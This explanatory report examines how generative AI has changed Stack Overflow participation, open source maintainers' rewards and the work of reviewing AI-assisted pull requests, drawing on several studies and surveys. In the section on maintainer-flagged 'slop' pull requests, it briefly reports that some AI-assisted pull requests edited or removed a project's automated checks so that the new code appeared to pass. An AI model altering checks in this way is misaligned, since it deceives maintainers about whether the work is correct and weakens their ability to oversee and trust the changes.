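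Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, by contrast, found large declines among users at several levels of experience and the smallest decline among first-time posters. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). Less established users tended to leave first, but departures among high-reputation users sped up and gradually closed the gap.

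The studies disagree partly about who counts as new. Burtch and colleagues go by account age, so they would treat someone who registered in 2016 and first posted in 2023 as established, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues would treat that person as a first-time poster. Ching used reputation scores. The studies also make different comparisons. If first-time posting also dropped on the mathematics and Russian-language sites, the drop would show up in a comparison with the previous year but largely cancel out in a comparison between sites.

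Timing could explain some of the rest. Burtch and colleagues' data end in March 2023. If experts left later than others, as Ching found, data ending that early would mostly show newcomers leaving.

Burtch and colleagues also measured account age only for people who asked questions, and experts mostly answer them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced and expert users cut back more on answers than on questions. So newcomers may have stopped asking questions while experts stopped answering them, and each study may have measured a different part of the decline.

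Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, compared people who mostly asked questions with people who mostly answered them, over the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. Among people with at least 10 posts in the year before the release, they classed those with at least 80% questions as consumers and those with at least 80% answers as producers. These groups were only 1.2% and 2.2% of users, because about 95% had posted fewer than 10 times. After the release, consumers asked fewer questions and producers gave fewer answers. Askers accepted a larger share of the producers' remaining answers.

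The average number of answers per consumer went up, mainly because many consumers who had written few answers stopped answering. Before the release, 7,308 of these consumers had answered at least one question, but only 3,413 did in the year after. The 4,506 who stopped had averaged only 1.83 answers each. The 2,802 who answered in both years wrote almost exactly as much as before, averaging 2.77 answers and then 2.75. Another 611 started answering and averaged 2.36, which also raised the overall average a little. Kim and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that ChatGPT may have helped people who used to lack the knowledge or confidence to answer, and consumers' answers did become more similar to ChatGPT's.

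The reasons experts left are less clear. Ching blames what he calls signal compression, meaning that a real expert's effort no longer stands out if anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with AI. Burtch, Lee and Chen instead pointed to the audience in *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement*, an earlier version of their study. People answer partly for status and career benefits, and both shrink when fewer people read the answers. In the 2024 version, they estimated that ChatGPT had cut daily visits by about 12%.

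Experts also had reasons to be angry with the company. In *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) studied reactions to four announcements about AI, including the deals that gave OpenAI and Google access to the archive. They read 81 posts by users with more than 1,000 reputation points, and nearly all the reactions about credit and payment were negative. "We are literally curating Google's data set for free", one user wrote. Some contributors deleted or garbled their own answers in protest. Scholtz and colleagues make no causal claim, and people who comment on such announcements are probably angrier than those who don't. But if experts left because of the company's deals, that would produce much the same pattern of departures that Ching found.

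Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers on 5 December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, so studies of the release also measure the ban's effect. *Unraveling the Impact*, which compares the site with a programming forum on Reddit, links the ban to fewer questions and answers, and possibly to fewer first-time contributors.

### Where the next experts would come from

Easy questions may have helped to produce the people who can answer hard ones. A beginner could find a good answer to a simple problem through a search engine, then return often enough to notice a question they could answer themselves. Answering it would force them to test their explanation, and others would correct it if it was wrong. Earning a few reputation points might encourage them to try a harder question next time. Easy questions also brought in the audience that experts answer for. "The routine questions are what generates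 traffic", Sharma told Knowledge at Wharton.

If this is how the site worked, a version with only hard questions might do well for a few years and then run out of experts. Han and colleagues similarly worry that beginners are losing a way into the field, but they infer this from the falling share of easy questions and did not follow any beginners.

Kim and colleagues' figures come closest to a test, since they show 4,506 habitual askers who stopped answering and only 611 who started. But they include no baseline for how many would have stopped in an ordinary year, and people who answer once or twice often never do so again. A proper test would compare how many users who began with easy questions before 2022 went on to answer hard ones with how many similar users who joined later did. Stack Overflow's public records go back to 2008, so the data exist, but none of these studies has used them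 that way.

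## How maintainers are rewarded when AI agents use their code

A package can gain users while its maintainer hears from fewer of them. Suppose a programmer wants to put a chart on a website. Without an agent, she compares a few charting packages, reads one package's documentation site, and perhaps files a bug report or buys the ready-made chart designs that the author sells on the site. A coding agent can install the same package and write the code in a couple of minutes, and she may never learn the package's name. The package still gains a user, but the maintainer doesn't get a visitor who might report a bug, offer them a job or buy something.

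How much a maintainer loses depends on what they get out of the project.

| Return | How it reaches the maintainer | Does it depend on engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Users see the maintainer's name in documentation and bug discussions | Yes |
| Job offers | An employer notices the work | Mostly |
| Consulting | A user who is stuck hires the person who knows the code best | Yes |
| Paid add-ons | Visitors to the documentation see the product and buy it | Yes |
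| An employer's own need | A company that relies on the package pays staff to maintain it | No |
| Grants | A foundation or government judges the package important | Very little |
| Enjoyment | The maintainer likes the work, or likes being thanked for it | Partly |

Agents can make maintaining a project more enjoyable. Balter (2026), in *AI made open source fun again*, describes a 15-year-old add-on for the publishing platform WordPress that he had nearly stopped maintaining, with only seven saved changes in all of 2023. Catching up had become more work than ignoring the project. Agents now do the chores, while he reads every change and makes the decisions. This takes him minutes instead of evenings. He is an experienced maintainer working on his own code, so his case provides little evidence about projects that have to earn money.

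### How better tools could leave fewer packages

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, first released in January 2026) presents the most detailed argument that agents will shrink open source. The paper is mainly an economic model.

The model begins with users choosing a package. Better packages attract more users, but tastes differ, so the best one doesn't get everybody. The probability that a user picks package k is

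Pr(k) = qₖ^σ ÷ (mₛ × q̄^σ)

where qₖ is the package's quality, mₛ is the number of published packages and q̄ is their average quality (averaged so that the probabilities add up to 1). The symbol σ measures how readily users switch to a better package. If there were only two packages, with qualities 2 and 1, and σ were 1.5, the better one would get 74% of users.

Developers spend Φ to build a package and only then learn how good it is. Most packages turn out mediocre and a few excellent. The symbol γ describes this spread, and a lower γ means more excellent packages. Publishing costs a further τ, for work such as packaging the code for others. A developer publishes if the expected reward covers τ. That reward is the value of one user to the maintainer, π, multiplied by the package's share of users. Developers keep starting projects until the expected profit just covers Φ.

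Developers also use existing packages to build new ones. The more good packages there are, the fewer resources it takes to build another. The parameter β is existing software's share of the inputs used to make new software.

Agents enter as a second way to use a package. Let ζ be how productive a package is through an agent, compared with using it directly. The share of users who choose the agent is

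v = ζ^θ ÷ (1 + ζ^θ)

where θ measures how readily people switch between the two ways. The expected utility, or benefit, from a package of quality q is

E[u] = q × (1 + ζ^θ)^(1/θ) = q × (1 − v)^(−1/θ)

If agents are exactly as productive as direct use (ζ = 1), half of users choose agents. When θ = 3, the average benefit still rises by 26%, because each user can pick whichever option suits them better.

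Finally, Koren and colleagues assume that the maintainer benefits only from direct users, so π falls to (1 − v) times its old value.

The paper's preferred values are 1.5 for σ, 3 for γ, one third for β, and 3 or 4 for θ. If θ is 3 and 70% of use passes through agents, the total reward from all users falls from 100 to 30. The weakest published package earns just enough to cover τ, and with these values the average one earns γ ÷ (γ − σ) = 2 times as much. The number of published packages is therefore the total reward divided by 2τ, so it also falls by 70%.

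Half of the pot covers the cost of publishing, and the other half covers the cost of building every project, including those that are never published. The number of projects started is therefore half the pot divided by Φ, the cost of building one project. Agents alone would lower Φ by about 12%, but developers also have far fewer packages to build on, so Φ ends up about 16% higher than before. With the pot at 30% of its previous size, the number of projects started falls by 74% (0.30 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 0.26).

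The number of projects started falls by more than the number published, so developers must be publishing a larger share of what they build. Weaker projects are published because they have fewer competitors, which lowers average quality, but only by about 5%. Nearly all of the harm in the model comes from having fewer packages.

The paper also models a case where only developers use agents, to build packages, while everyone else still uses packages directly. The next table applies the paper's formulas to both cases, again with v at 70% and θ at 3.

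| | Only developers use agents | Users do too, and maintainers earn nothing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages published | No change | −70% |
| Average quality | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

When only professionals use agents, the result reverses. Building software takes less work and the total reward for maintainers stays the same, so developers start more projects and publish the best of them. Koren and colleagues treat this as the short run, before ordinary users change their habits. Once they do, agents make each package about 49% more useful, but that does not make up for the loss of so many packages.

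### What the 84% figure means

According to the paper, if 70% of use passes through agents, each user who relies on an agent must be worth at least 84% as much to maintainers as a direct user, or developers will start fewer projects than before. At that per-user rate, people who use agents would account for about 66% of all revenue (0.7 × 0.84 = 0.59, out of a total of 0.89).

If use through agents earns nothing, the same 84% is also the minimum share of revenue that must come from sources unrelated to how people use the software, such as grants. Both figures depend on β and drop to about 72% when β is two thirds, the highest value that Koren and colleagues consider plausible.

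These numbers are also based on a demanding target, which is to have as many new projects as before. Users could be equally well off with fewer packages if agents made each one more useful. The paper's equations imply that users would be as well off as before if someone using an agent were worth about 35% as much to maintainers as a direct user. There would then be 45% fewer packages, of the same average quality. The paper's strongest conclusion, that open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption", applies only if maintainers' income depends entirely on direct engagement.

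The calibration is also rough. No one has measured σ for open source, so the paper takes it from a study of video games. It infers θ from how many people adopted coding assistants and from trials in which assistants raised productivity by 26% to 56%. Agents in late 2026 are much better than the tools in those trials, which could push the result either way. If a package were twice as productive through an agent and 30% of use stayed direct, θ would have to be about 1.2. Average quality and users' benefit would then both rise under the paper's formulas, although the number of packages would still fall by 70%. But if θ is 3, the same doubling in productivity would move 89% of use to agents and make the decline worse. The result therefore depends heavily on whether many people keep using packages directly when agents are clearly better.

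The 70% is also an illustration. Koren and colleagues cite research in which AI's share of Python functions rose from almost nothing to 29% in two years, but that measures who writes the code, not who reads a package's documentation. Programmers may read it or skip it whether or not an agent writes their code.

The model also holds the number of users fixed, while agents let many more people build software. Suppose a package has 1,000 users, each worth $1 a year to its maintainer. If 70% of use moves to agents and earns nothing, income falls to $300. If the share of direct use stays at 30%, the package would need 3,333 users, about 3.3 times as many as before, to bring in $1,000 again. If 90% of use went through agents, it would need ten times as many. Growth on that scale is possible, but people who could not build software before agents existed are probably the least likely to read documentation,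 so the share of use that earns nothing would rise as they made up more of the growth.

### Tailwind

The best-known real case is Tailwind CSS, a free framework for styling web pages. Its company, Tailwind Labs, sold website templates and other ready-made designs, which many customers discovered through the framework's documentation. In January 2026 the framework's creator, Adam Wathan, commented on a proposal to make the documentation easier for AI models to read. He said that downloads of the framework had gone up, but traffic to the documentation was down about 40% and revenue was down close to 80%.

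This looks like the mechanism in the model, but the drop in traffic explains only part of the drop in revenue. If revenue per visit had stayed the same, total revenue would also have fallen by 40%. Instead, revenue per visit fell to about a third of its earlier level (0.2 ÷ 0.6), assuming the two figures cover the same period. One likely reason is that coding assistants can produce the kind of page design Tailwind Labs was selling. That would hurt any company that sells templates, whether or not it also gives away a framework. Remaining visitors may also have been less inclined to buy, or most interested people may already have had the templates.

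In September 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify acquired Tailwind Labs and took its team in-house (Nichols, 2026, *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*). The Tailwind framework was by then installed more than 110 million times a week, according to Wathan (2026, *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*). Wathan wrote that he had always wanted to develop it in service of a real product, and that Shopify depends on it and wants it maintained. The framework keeps its open licence, but the company's two paid products, Tailwind Plus and ui.sh, will close to new customers, according to Realtime JSer.info (2026, *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*).

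The template business is winding down, but the package is still maintained. Its upkeep used to depend on visitors who bought something, and now depends on Shopify, an employer that needs the software. Users may be no worse off as long as Shopify's priorities match theirs. If those priorities diverge, the licence allows others to continue the framework, but they would have to find the people and money.

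Tailwind Labs is only one example of use and income moving in opposite directions, so it can't show how often this happens. Nobody has compared it with a similar company whose customers had no access to AI. Companies may also do well. According to Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026), the Linux Foundation, which supports many large open source projects, found that 72% of commercial open source companies report a net positive impact from AI. But a survey of companies leaves out unpaid maintainers, and probably most of the companies that have already failed.

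There is little broader evidence that downloads rise without a matching rise in engagement. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, a press article quoted on the forum Tildes, reports that Koren's group also tested six coding models. Packages that the models often recommended had large increases in downloads, without a matching increase in the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. The group's economic model predicts this pattern. But automated systems often download a package again each time they rebuild a program, and an agent that tries several versions of a project may install the same package each time. Some of the gap between downloads and engagement could therefore exist even if nobody had stopped reading documentation.

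High popularity figures alone don't seem to attract people to a project. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) reports two field experiments. The first added stars, a kind of public bookmark, to projects on GitHub, and the second inflated the official download counts of Python packages. Neither change had much effect on genuine downloads or contributions, which the second experiment measured three months later. The artificial increases were modest and the experiments were too small to detect subtle effects, but maintainers should probably not expect higher download counts from agents to bring in contributors.

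### Who depends on engagement

Open source has never had a single source of income, although the worst case in the model assumes that every maintainer lives off direct users. Large technology companies employ teams to work on projects they need, and others sell support or extra features to big customers. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. Agents do not directly threaten this money, because a company that runs its business on a database needs someone to maintain it whether or not its programmers read the manual.

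Koren and colleagues reply that such funding falls well short of 84% of the total in many parts of open source. That is a fair reply if the aim is to keep the number of new projects constant. But by the same equations, users would break even if about 35% of income did not depend on engagement, and some parts of open source may well be above that. An average would hide large differences between packages, though, because companies pay for the ones they know they need, and a volunteer's small package may get nothing.

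404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* raises the question of where the next Linux will come from if the maintainers of small projects give up. Linux now has corporate backing, but it began as one student's project, and no employer pays for a project before it exists. Engagement probably matters most at this early stage, when a project needs its first few hundred users to notice it, complain about it and tell other people.

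Agents could make this stage harder in a way the model leaves out. In the model, users pick a package before deciding whether to use an agent, so agents can't influence the choice. In practice the agent often picks, and it may favour packages already common in its training data. In the Tildes discussion, one reader asked whether Vue, a tool for building web pages whose creator made a living from donations, could have caught on if AI had been recommending its more popular rival React. If agents do concentrate use this way, established packages could gain while new ones struggle, even if total rewards stay the same.

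Many important packages had little engagement to lose. A package that handles compressed files may sit inside thousands of programs whose authors have never heard of it. Its maintainer got few visitors before agents, so wouldn't notice much difference now. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats such infrastructure like any other package. The most exposed projects are probably those like Tailwind, which programmers chose by name and looked up often.

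The model also keeps the cost of publishing, τ, fixed. If τ includes upkeep, Balter's experience suggests that agents can lower it considerably. The number of published packages depends on π divided by τ, so if both fell by 70%, developers would publish as many packages as before. The packages would be about a third worse on average, since developers would still start fewer projects and publish a larger share of them. For other maintainers, upkeep may be taking more work, because coding tools also increase the number of contributions they have to review. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that authors at the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, have warned of this and added that many of these projects have no reliable funding.

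### When agents write the code afresh

Agents do not always need a package. Left-pad, one of the most famous small packages, had 11 lines of code that added characters to the start of a piece of text until it reached a chosen length. When its author withdrew it in March 2016, much larger programs that relied on it could no longer be built. An agent can write those 11 lines faster than it can look for a package.

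In the model, people who use agents still use packages, so the maintainer loses income but keeps the users. If the agent writes the code itself instead, the maintainer loses the users too. But losing a package matters less if anyone can replace it in seconds, so the 70% drop in the worked example would be much less alarming if most of the missing packages were small ones like left-pad.

Giving a program its own copy of a simple function also has a security benefit, because the program can't receive a malicious update to that function. Every package a program relies on gives attackers another way in. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026), a paper about Python packages, lists a security notice from that year about malicious code in litellm, a package for connecting programs to AI models.

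A function that an agent writes in place of a shared package can't receive useful updates. One fix to a shared package can serve a thousand programs, but if agents write the function anew for each program, each version may have its own faults, which somebody has to find separately. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, said in the article quoted on Tildes that writing code the first time was never the problem for a project, compared with maintaining it over the years. People who don't understand the code they have will need AI for every later repair.

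Sharing one maintained package matters more when the code has to change often or when mistakes are hard to notice. Code that pads text can stay the same for years. A package that converts times between countries has to change whenever a government changes its time zone or daylight saving rules, so a copy that was correct in March may be wrong by October. Packages that connect to other companies' services also have to keep up with changes. Mistakes in encryption code can go unnoticed until somebody exploits them, so having many people check one version is better than writing a new version for each program. Agents could keep a thousand copies up to date if someone ran them regularly and paid for it, but they would be repeating the same work a thousand times.

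Agents may also rebuild whole products. A program's tests describe in detail what it should do, so an agent could use them to build a competitor without copying the code. In February 2026 the makers of tldraw, a drawing tool, discussed moving their tests out of public view, as Bleasel (2026) recounts in *The value of open source*. The head of tldraw later said the proposal was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public. But Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source code in April.

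Bleasel doubts that easy imitation changes much for companies, because anyone could always copy their open source code for free. In his view, their value already had to come from other things, such as users' trust in code they can inspect, the community, a hosted version that spares customers from running the software themselves, and the knowledge of the people who made it. This argument is convincing for a company that sells hosting. It is less convincing for companies that relied on licence terms to keep competitors away, because a program rebuilt from the original's tests may not legally be a copy.

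### Paying for use by agents

Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies would share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how much the companies' agents use each package. Agents already record which packages they load, so collecting audited usage figures would be cheap and not very intrusive, the paper argues. It reports no trial of such a scheme.

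It is hard to count how much AI agents use each package. Suppose an AI company sets aside $1 million a month and divides it according to how often its agents load each package. A charting package may load forty smaller ones. If the company pays only for packages that the agent loads directly, the maintainers of those forty get nothing, although the chart would not work without them. If it pays the same for every package loaded, an 11-line helper earns as much as the charting package, and maintainers can raise their income by splitting one package into ten. The download experiments in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* show that outsiders can inflate public counts. An AI company's own records would be harder to fake, but people could still run agents just to load their own packages.

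Paying maintainers by use could also speed up the replacement of packages with code written by agents. If an AI company owes money each time its agent loads a package but nothing when the agent writes the same function itself, the company has a reason to train agents to avoid packages. Paying maintainers a fixed share of the company's revenue would weaken this incentive, because the company would owe the same total either way.

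It is also unclear why AI companies would agree to pay. Open source licences let anyone use the code for free, so payment would have to be voluntary or required by law. If only one company paid, it would have higher costs than its competitors. Koren and colleagues see coordination among AI companies as the main obstacle. Even if the large companies agreed to pay, people can run freely downloadable models on their own computers, which may produce no subscription revenue to share.

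Grants and sponsorship avoid most of the counting. They can come from companies, foundations, governments, or individuals, who can pay maintainers directly through services such as GitHub Sponsors. In the model, this money keeps projects going even if direct use disappears. Someone still has to decide who gets it, and donors tend to know the more visible packages. A fault in an obscure package can spread to everything that relies on it, so the best use of a grant may be a project that few donors have heard of. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* takes this approach to support for Python packages, examining how changes in the maintenance of one package affect those that depend on it.

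Maintainers can also sell things that agents do not replace, such as a hosted version of their software or support contracts for large companies. Koren and colleagues expect such sales to slow the decline but not prevent it if maintainers earn nothing when agents use their software. But an agent can also bring in paying customers who have never opened the documentation. For example, it might set up the hosted version of a database because that is quicker than installing it.

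## AI-assisted contributions and the work of reviewing them

Coding assistants may reduce the number of visitors to a project, but they also bring in pull requests from people who could not have written one before. More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful ones, and somebody has to find time to read even a useful one before the project can benefit from it.

Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a month for reviewing and spends half an hour on each pull request. Twenty arrive every month, and 16 of them are worth merging. Then assistants bring in another 40, of which only 4 are worth merging. If the maintainer can't tell them apart without reading them and picks at random, the month changes like this (the numbers are invented):

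| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests received | 20 | 60 |
| Worth merging | 16 | 20 |
| Reviewed in ten hours | 20 | 20 |
| Merged | 16 | about 7 |

The project now receives more good contributions than before but merges fewer than half as many as it used to. Real maintainers do better because they don't pick contributions at random. They can start with contributions from people they know, or close obvious junk after a glance. But then they may never read a good fix from a stranger, or may close it along with the junk.

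### What effort used to show

Before AI coding assistants, contributors usually spent more time on a change than its reviewers did. A contributor might take an evening to find and fix a fault in an unfamiliar program, and the maintainer might take half an hour to read the fix. The maintainer could infer from that effort that the contributor cared about the problem, had read at least some of the code and would probably answer questions about it. Effort didn't guarantee quality, since people could spend a weekend on a feature that nobody wanted.

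An agent can produce a change from a one-sentence request, so the sender may spend only two minutes on it. The reviewer still has to work out whether the change is correct, whether it suits the project and whether anyone will be around to repair it later. Reviewing can even become harder, because careless code looks careless less often than it used to and so takes longer to spot. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) describes submissions that look clean at first glance but lack proper tests or ignore how the rest of the project fits together.

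AI assistants have also changed the conversation after the first review. When maintainers explained mistakes to newcomers, they were partly training future colleagues. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a component for building text-based command windows into other programs. He reports in de Icaza (2026), *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, that some contributors paste his comments into a chat assistant and post whatever comes back. The maintainer is then in effect prompting an AI model through the contributor, and could get the same result faster without the contributor.

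The effort of writing a change kept out careless contributors, but it also kept out people who had found a real problem and couldn't program well enough to fix it. AI assistants make it easier for both groups to contribute, so the effect on projects has to be measured.

### Occasional contributors did more, core contributors less

The earliest of the four main studies is about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that began as an autocomplete tool. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) covers open source projects owned by Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, between July 2020 and July 2022. In June 2021 GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot that officially supported only five languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare 1,660 projects written mainly in those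 languages with 1,095 written mainly in others, such as Java and C++. They couldn't see who used Copilot, but Microsoft and GitHub employees were among the few people with access.

Projects in the supported languages received 4.3% more pull requests than expected from the comparison. For a given number of pull requests, authors also had to do 2.4% more rework, measured by the number of commits (saved changes to the code) they added after first submitting a pull request. The gap in rework tended to widen over the following year.

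Xu and colleagues also followed 1,699 contributors and sorted them into quarters by how many commits each had made before the preview. The least active quarter then made 43.5% more commits and sent 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter, the core contributors, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests.

The researchers conclude that reviewing beginners' AI-assisted code left experts less time to write their own. The direction of the results fits this account, but the sizes don't fit well. Before Copilot, a core contributor made an average of 976 commits and 166 reviews a year. A 6.5% increase in reviews is about 11 more a year, while a 19% fall in commits is about 185 fewer. If the extra reviews alone caused the fall, each one displaced about 17 commits. Reviews may also have become longer, but something else probably contributed.

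One possible explanation is how the researchers formed the groups. People who are unusually active or inactive one year tend to return toward their usual level the next, with or without Copilot. The comparison removes this pattern if the researchers grouped contributors in the other languages the same way, but the paper's equations don't show clearly whether they did. The 43.5% is also relative to a low base, so it may amount to only a few commits per person.

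The Copilot of 2021 offered only autocomplete, so the 2.4% increase in rework is a poor guide to what agents do to a project.

### Projects where the author is also the reviewer

*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) covers newer tools, including Cursor and Claude Code, and its findings are less alarming. Fang, Zhang and colleagues collected 13,360 AI sessions that took place between September 2024 and March 2026. The sessions came from 1,356 public projects that used SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's conversations with an assistant next to the code.

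About half of the projects had recorded AI sessions before appearing on GitHub, so only 608 were suitable for a before-and-after comparison. In those, the average number of active contributors rose from 1.4 to 1.7, and the share of pull requests that maintainers merged did not fall significantly. The researchers also found no broad decline in the signs of code quality they could measure, such as automated test results.

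The steady merge rate is weaker evidence than it seems. The average project received 5.1 pull requests before adoption and 6.3 after, and the number merged fell from 4.1 to 3.9. Dividing these averages gives a merge rate of 80% before and 62% after. A few busy projects can dominate averages like these, so Fang and colleagues had good reason to compare each project with itself. But at least half of the projects had no pull requests in either period, so the test could easily have missed a real decline.

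The study also has no comparison group. After adoption, average monthly commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7, and the average time to resolve bug reports and other requests rose from 10.5 to 29 days. Many young projects slow down after a few months anyway, so neither change can safely be attributed to AI.

Typical projects in this study had one active contributor, before and after. In such a project, the person who prompts the assistant also decides what to keep and has to repair any bad code, so the reviewing can't be passed on to a stranger. Fang and colleagues also surveyed developers, and the answers fit this explanation, though only 25 replied. Respondents worried more about other people's AI-generated code than about their own, and expected it to be harder to maintain.

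Participation did not widen in a group of 114 older projects, which had five contributors on average. The share of their contributors who were active fell from 88% to 74%. The rise in contributors may therefore be limited to small, new projects.

### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop by labelling them or changing their titles. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

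The earliest flagged pull request dates from July 2024, and there were very few for another year. Maintainers flagged 13 of the pull requests opened in September 2025, 62 of those from January 2026 and 342 of those from May 2026. The number then levelled off, with 327 in June and 335 in July, the last month in the data.

The typical pull request among these contained a single commit that changed 37 lines in two files, although a few were as enormous as slop is reputed to be. A 2014 study by Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen, which Raskin and colleagues use as a baseline, found the same typical number of commits and files in ordinary pull requests from before AI coding tools.

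Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests referred to a problem already listed on the project's page. Many senders may have given an agent an item from the list without having had the problem themselves. Raskin and colleagues classified the reasons maintainers gave for flagging or closing the pull requests. The most common specific reasons included breaking the project's AI policy (141 cases), making changes that made no sense (122), offering no visible benefit (92) and duplicating another open pull request (76). In 64 cases, the change didn't fix the problem. A few pull requests edited or removed the project's automated checks, which made the new code appear to pass.

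Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, and in another 117 said only that the work looked AI-generated. Raskin and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains this, although some maintainers may have decided not to argue with the senders. Maintainers could also have mislabelled clumsy work that a beginner wrote without AI. Only 4% of authors protested, which suggests that such mistakes were not very common, but some discouraged beginners might have left without protesting.

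Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests labeled "slop", or 0.6%, compared with about 85% of pull requests in the 2014 baseline. This contrast is very weak evidence about AI-assisted work in general, because maintainers rarely label a pull request "slop" if they intend to accept it, so a good AI-assisted pull request would not be in the data.

The same problem affects the figures on disclosure. Contributors disclosed their use of AI at the outset in 14% of the flagged pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. But over half of the respondents to a survey by CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts projects for running software in the cloud, thought contributors should always disclose AI assistance. People who disclose it may also be more careful, so their work would be less likely to get flagged and the 14% would understate how often contributors disclose their use of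 AI.

Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests, and two projects accounted for 42% of them. These were Transformers, a widely used library for running AI models, with 454, and click, a Python package for building command-line programs, with 291. The true number of affected projects must be higher, since many maintainers close junk pull requests without using the word "slop". Part of the rise could also be due to the word becoming more common.

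Afroz, Miller and colleagues, whose results Raskin and colleagues summarise, avoid the problem with labels. They analysed 294 projects and found that the number of pull requests rose in 2025 while the share that maintainers merged fell. That share fell further for one-time contributors than for others. This matches the invented example and makes it unlikely that the rise in slop is only a change of vocabulary.

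### Why the size of a project matters

The relationship between the people who send pull requests and those who review them may help explain why these findings differ. In the small projects that Fang and colleagues studied, the same person often did both. In Microsoft's projects, many contributors probably worked with the reviewers and would still be there to answer for bad code. Transformers gets contributions from people around the world whom its maintainers will never hear from again. Raskin and colleagues mention possible motives such as wanting an accepted change to a famous project on one's GitHub profile, curiosity about what an agent can do, and a sincere wish to help.

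Well-known projects attract more contributors but not more reviewers. The most direct evidence is a survey of 234 open source contributors and maintainers, released in October 2026. According to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59% of maintainers said that contributions had increased since generative AI took off, as did 69% in projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, and 31% in the large projects.

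Carter reports that 64% of maintainers of large projects said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Burnout had replaced code quality as their main concern, while maintainers of smaller projects still worried most about quality. A project with 300 contributors may have only five or six people who know its core well enough to approve a change there. A large project therefore may not spread the extra work over more people, although Zorz (2026) observes, in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, that one might expect it to.

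Those percentages of slop are people's guesses, and it isn't entirely clear what they were estimating. Zorz describes the category as code that is low quality or AI-generated, which would include good AI-assisted work, while the Linux Foundation describes it as low-quality AI slop. Under either description, the 25% is hard to compare with the 76 projects out of 10,000, because the 25% comes from people's impressions of their queues and the 76 comes from a particular label.

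Changes to mature projects are also harder to review. In a new project, a change that works is often good enough, but after ten years the code contains many decisions that somebody made for a good reason and never wrote down. For example, a strange-looking line may be there because one old model of printer needs it. If an agent tidies up that line, the change can look sensible and pass every test, and the project then depends on a reviewer remembering why the line was needed.

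Project size and maturity can't explain all the differences between the studies, because the tools also changed. The Copilot study covers the autocomplete of 2021, while most of the contributions flagged as slop date from 2026, when agents could send a pull request with hardly any human involvement. The survey asked about small and large projects at the same time, so older tools don't explain the differences it found between them.

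SwiftTerm, which is seven years old, shows that an established project can benefit from AI-assisted contributions. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI. Early on, he looked through other people's modified copies of SwiftTerm and found "fundamentally wrong" repairs that hid a symptom without fixing the fault. In one copy, somebody had apparently set an agent to fix all of his open bug reports at once, and none of the results were worth merging. Over the past year, the fixes have gone from wrong to roughly right. People who used to send him complaints now send detailed pull requests, and he is grateful for them.

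He sees each pull request as proof that a real user ran into a real problem. That is probably truer of SwiftTerm than of Transformers. Few people have heard of a component for building command windows unless they need one, so SwiftTerm attracts little attention from people who want a famous project on their profile. His account also comes from one expert who enjoys working with AI, and he acknowledges that larger projects with overstretched volunteers face a harder problem.

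### Using AI to review

De Icaza has AI models from two companies review a contribution before he reads it line by line. He says the reviews find design flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace. He then passes the findings on to the contributor, or finishes the work himself if the contributor has disappeared. He pays for the models and considers it worthwhile. According to Zorz, three in four maintainers use AI to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for mistakes in its logic.

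If AI reduces the effort of reviewing as much as it reduced the effort of writing, the imbalance between sender and reviewer could disappear. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), three of the researchers behind the Copilot study, tested how far this has happened. Their paper, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, examines Copilot Reviewer, which GitHub introduced in February 2025. The tool comments on pull requests and suggests corrections, but a human maintainer still decides whether to merge. The study covers 3,937 Python projects and about 975,000 pull requests from March 2024 to February 2026, and compares 689 maintainers who began using the tool with 1,902 who did not.

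After adopting Copilot, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and dealt with 14% more review comments on each. The number of pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, then declined, eventually falling below the comparison group's level. These pull requests also became smaller. The number from bots, which are accounts operated by programs, rose steadily. When Copilot had reviewed a pull request, maintainers merged it at a 4% higher rate if it came from a human and at a 21.5% lower rate if it came from a bot.

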